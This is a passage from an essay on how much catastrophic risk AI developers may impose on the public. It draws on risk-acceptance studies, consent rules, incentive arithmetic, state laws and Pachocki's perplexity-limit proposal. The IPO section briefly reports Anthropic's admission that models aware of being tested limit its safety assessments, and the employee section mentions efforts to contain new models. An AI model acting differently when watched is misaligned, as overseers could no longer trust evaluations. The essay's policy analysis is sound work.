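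These figures became famous, but they rest on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, point out that the line for involuntary risks had only four points, and that Starr had no benefit figure for one of them, natural hazards. When they refitted his data without that point, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The points also depended heavily on how benefits were valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, whereas another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they have some control over it and can avoid it, but they doubted that anyone could quantify the difference from such records.

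In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also said how much safer each would have to be, or how much more dangerous it could become, to be just acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high, and saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. The levels of risk they called acceptable, however, were higher for more beneficial activities. They also accepted more risk from activities that were voluntary, familiar and controllable.

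Starr treats a risk that people have lived with for decades as one they have accepted. Fischhoff's participants lived with the same risks and objected to most of them, which suggests that accident records partly reflect what people put up with for lack of a better choice. A defender of Starr could answer that someone who asks for a safer car on a questionnaire gives up nothing by doing so, and may not pay for one. Fischhoff's participants were also 76 members of one organisation, too narrow a group to represent a country.

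Neither study can supply a limit for AI, but both suggest people would want a strict one. Most victims of an AI disaster would not have chosen the risk, the technology is new, and even specialists understand it poorly. Starr's argument also depends on society surviving and correcting its errors.

Most polls about AI don't measure how much risk people would accept. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites a finding that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the Future of Life Institute's poll found similar support for holding back superintelligence. Someone could give either answer whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe or none at all. To find out which, pollsters would have to ask about probabilities, and people handle small ones badly. According to *Risk within reason*, a 1990 article by the economists Richard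 Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, and even scientists may not appreciate how much more worthwhile it is to address the larger one. Fischhoff's method of asking how much safer something would have to be than it is now avoids bare probabilities, but it requires people to have some idea of the present risk.

### Why nobody can collect consent to AI risk

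Medical researchers also expose some people to risk for the benefit of others, since a trial often helps future patients more than its participants. American federal rules therefore require both a review board's approval and each participant's informed consent, and neither can replace the other. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. Participants who then consent may withdraw at any time.

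An AI developer can carry out the first kind of review, though it usually reviews itself. It cannot obtain the second approval. Customers who accept its terms of use agree only for themselves, while the people in danger may include everyone whose hospital, bank or water supply runs on software. If each of them had to consent, any one of eight billion people could stop the release by refusing. Children and people not yet born can't consent, and nobody can opt out of the risk once criminals have the model.

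Research ethics has an exception to consent that comes closer to the case of AI. Doctors sometimes need to test emergency treatments on unconscious patients who will die or suffer badly without help. American rules allow this without consent if the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves stand to benefit. The researchers must first consult the community where the trial will take place and publish its plans and risks, and an independent committee must monitor the results. A developer could do all of this, but would find it harder to show that the people at risk stand to benefit, because a hospital that never uses the flaw-finding model gains little from it and still faces criminals who use it.

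Sending AI projects to existing review boards would not solve the problem. Under the federal rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge as risks of the research. A board could approve an experiment because its 150 volunteers were safe, but its remit would not include what the resulting model might do to everyone else.

### How a company's appetite can exceed society's

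The developer in the earlier example would earn $2 billion from a release but could cause a $500 billion disaster. It can lose only its $20 billion in assets, because shareholders are not liable for a company's remaining debts. If customers would gain another $8 billion, society would gain $10 billion in all. A release is worthwhile for each party as long as its gain exceeds its possible loss multiplied by the chance of disaster. The developer therefore benefits if that chance is below 10 per cent (2 ÷ 20), but society benefits only if it is below 2 per cent (10 ÷ 500).

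Now a rival is about to release a similar model. If the developer holds back, it will lose $3 billion of its existing business, so releasing is worth $5 billion to it. Society gains only $2 billion from the release, because customers could get most of those benefits from the rival. Assume the developer's model still adds its full risk of disaster, as it would if the danger was that the developer might lose control of it.

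| | Gain from release ($ billion) | Largest loss ($ billion) | Highest chance of disaster at which release pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no rival | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Society, no rival | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Developer, with a rival | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Society, with a rival | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |

The developer's ceiling on acceptable risk used to be five times society's ceiling and is now more than sixty times society's, although nobody at the company has become more reckless.

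A company's appetite can also be too small. If customers gained $98 billion instead of $8 billion and there was no rival, society's ceiling would be 20 per cent. The developer, which collects $2 billion of the gains, would still stop at 10 per cent. People who expect AI to cure major diseases may find this version more realistic. This version becomes less plausible as the possible disaster gets worse, because the developer would lose $20 billion however many people died.

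In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading companies also wrote, in a letter printed in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

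### Executives, shareholders and employees

The executives and boards of AI companies decide how much risk to accept, and some of them say they should not be the ones to decide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). Two months earlier he had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That figure covers the whole of AI, and he may believe that Anthropic's work lowers it, but it is still far higher than HSE's guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public.

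OpenAI has written that decisions about whether and how to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, must depend on people's ability to keep control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". A company can't make such a democratic choice itself, but it can delay the work until one has been made.

Investors are at least warned about the risks. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public and devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 pages to risks in its own filing. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them adequately. In an earlier draft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares,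 warning humanity of existential risk*, it also admitted that models' awareness that they are being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

A company's list of risk factors protects people who might buy its shares. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a safety failure could hurt its business by damaging its reputation, causing a public backlash or leading to stricter regulation. Investors can decide that the likely profit is worth the risk, or put their money elsewhere. The warning also refers to the rest of humanity, who have neither option. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted by CBS News, calls this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

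Selling shares may also raise the financial cost of caution. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, and at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. With these commitments, Anthropic needs its next model to sell, and new shareholders will expect it to.

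Employees know more than investors about unreleased models, and some are worried. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a November 2026 Axios report that cited more than two dozen sources. According to the report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for ways to contain new models, and colleagues disagreed about whether to release them, keep them for internal use or stop development. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and the employees with these fears could be a small minority of the thousands who work there. But their complaint is about who decides, and the executives they criticise would have to act on it.

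### What the law leaves to the company

American states have so far regulated mainly what companies must disclose. California's law, SB 53, followed an expert report commissioned by the governor. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes the draft, in which the experts recalled how the tobacco and energy industries, which knew much more than the public, had undermined evidence of danger. The experts recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and incident reporting.

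California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no maximum probability for such a risk. A developer has to explain how it sets its own thresholds, but it can choose lax ones. If it doesn't follow its framework, it can be fined at most $1 million per violation, a two-thousandth of what the developer in the example would earn from its release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

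New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 similarly banned releases with an unreasonable risk, but the state then rewrote the act to resemble California's law, which has no such ban. New York still leaves developers to write their own frameworks.

Illinois has added an audit law. Audits could have helped with problems such as Anthropic's missing biological filters. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework has to accept the framework's limits. A developer that promised to stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and did so, would pass even if 90 per cent was not enough. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to justify their limits, but the signatories still write those limits themselves.

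The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves even more to the companies. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord could make a company keep to its limits more carefully without changing those limits.

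### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to set some limits together. On 6 September 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and on the same day it announced that its research organisation now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In November he proposed that developers commit to limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone".

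He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text). Lower perplexity means better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models acquired their striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37 per cent, and the models below 0.8 give it more than 45 per cent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 and thinks a flood of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027.

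A perplexity limit is an indirect capability threshold, because the score does not correspond to any particular danger. Its advantage is that developers could agree on it before anyone knew what the next model would be able to do. Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. One is that laboratories use different test data, so their scores are not directly comparable; Microsoft's AI chief makes the same objection (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). Another is that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity.

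In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this last weakness matters. Among openly published reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, ability still grew about half as fast as among the best open models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). On that estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models, which might improve faster by other means if a cap left them no alternative.

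OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, but Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, and no other laboratory had publicly replied by 23 November, according to Infobae. Even a complete agreement would solve only one of the two problems in the numerical example. If every developer held back, none would lose business to a rival, and the developer's ceiling would fall from 25 to 10 per cent. It would still be above society's 2 per cent, because each company could still lose no more than its assets.

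### Who should set the limit

The best argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they know the most about their models. A developer can test a new ability within days of noticing it, while a legislature may need a year to pass a rule, which would then address an older model. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can also stop without being ordered to. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says developers whose models caused damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability. He regards the present fears as a distraction, not a reason for regulation (Tom's Hardware). Prison might deter an executive when a fine would not. But a company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth, and prosecutors would have to prove a crime after the disaster.

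A company's knowledge makes it better qualified to estimate a risk than to accept that risk for others. An engineer may know exactly how likely a dam is to fail and still have no right to decide whether the village below should bear the risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that Google alone decided where one of its thresholds lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds, with margins for uncertainty. They do not count industry bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

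Regulators have a mandate from voters and gain nothing from a release, but they depend on developers for much of their evidence, and political shifts can change the limits they set. Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI, while the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections could bring new rules, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would struggle to plan around a limit that changed with each election, but voters could remove the people who set it, which they cannot do to a company's board.

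Public deliberation would involve the people at risk more directly. A government could choose a few hundred citizens by lot, pay them to question specialists over several weekends, and ask them what risks they would accept. This would give better answers than a poll, because the participants would have time to learn what a risk of 1 in 10,000 means and to compare it with the risks of dams, vaccines and flying. They might still misjudge small probabilities, and whoever chose the specialists could influence the result. Britain took a slower version of this approach to research on human embryos. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock took evidence from the public and proposed in 1984 that nobody should keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Parliament debated the limit and made it law in 1990, and it has applied to scientists since.

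A citizens' panel can deliberate over whether a risk limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, because the choice depends on values, but it can't judge whether a filter meets the limit. That takes a regulator with technical staff and test results from the developer. Under this arrangement, companies would keep most of their discretion over methods but would no longer decide how much danger other people should bear.

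Even if Americans chose a risk limit fairly, most of the people it affected would have no say in it. Criminals can use a model developed in San Francisco to attack a hospital in Nairobi, whose patients do not vote for Congress or California's legislature. No international body has the standing on AI that the International Commission on Radiological Protection has on radiation dose limits.
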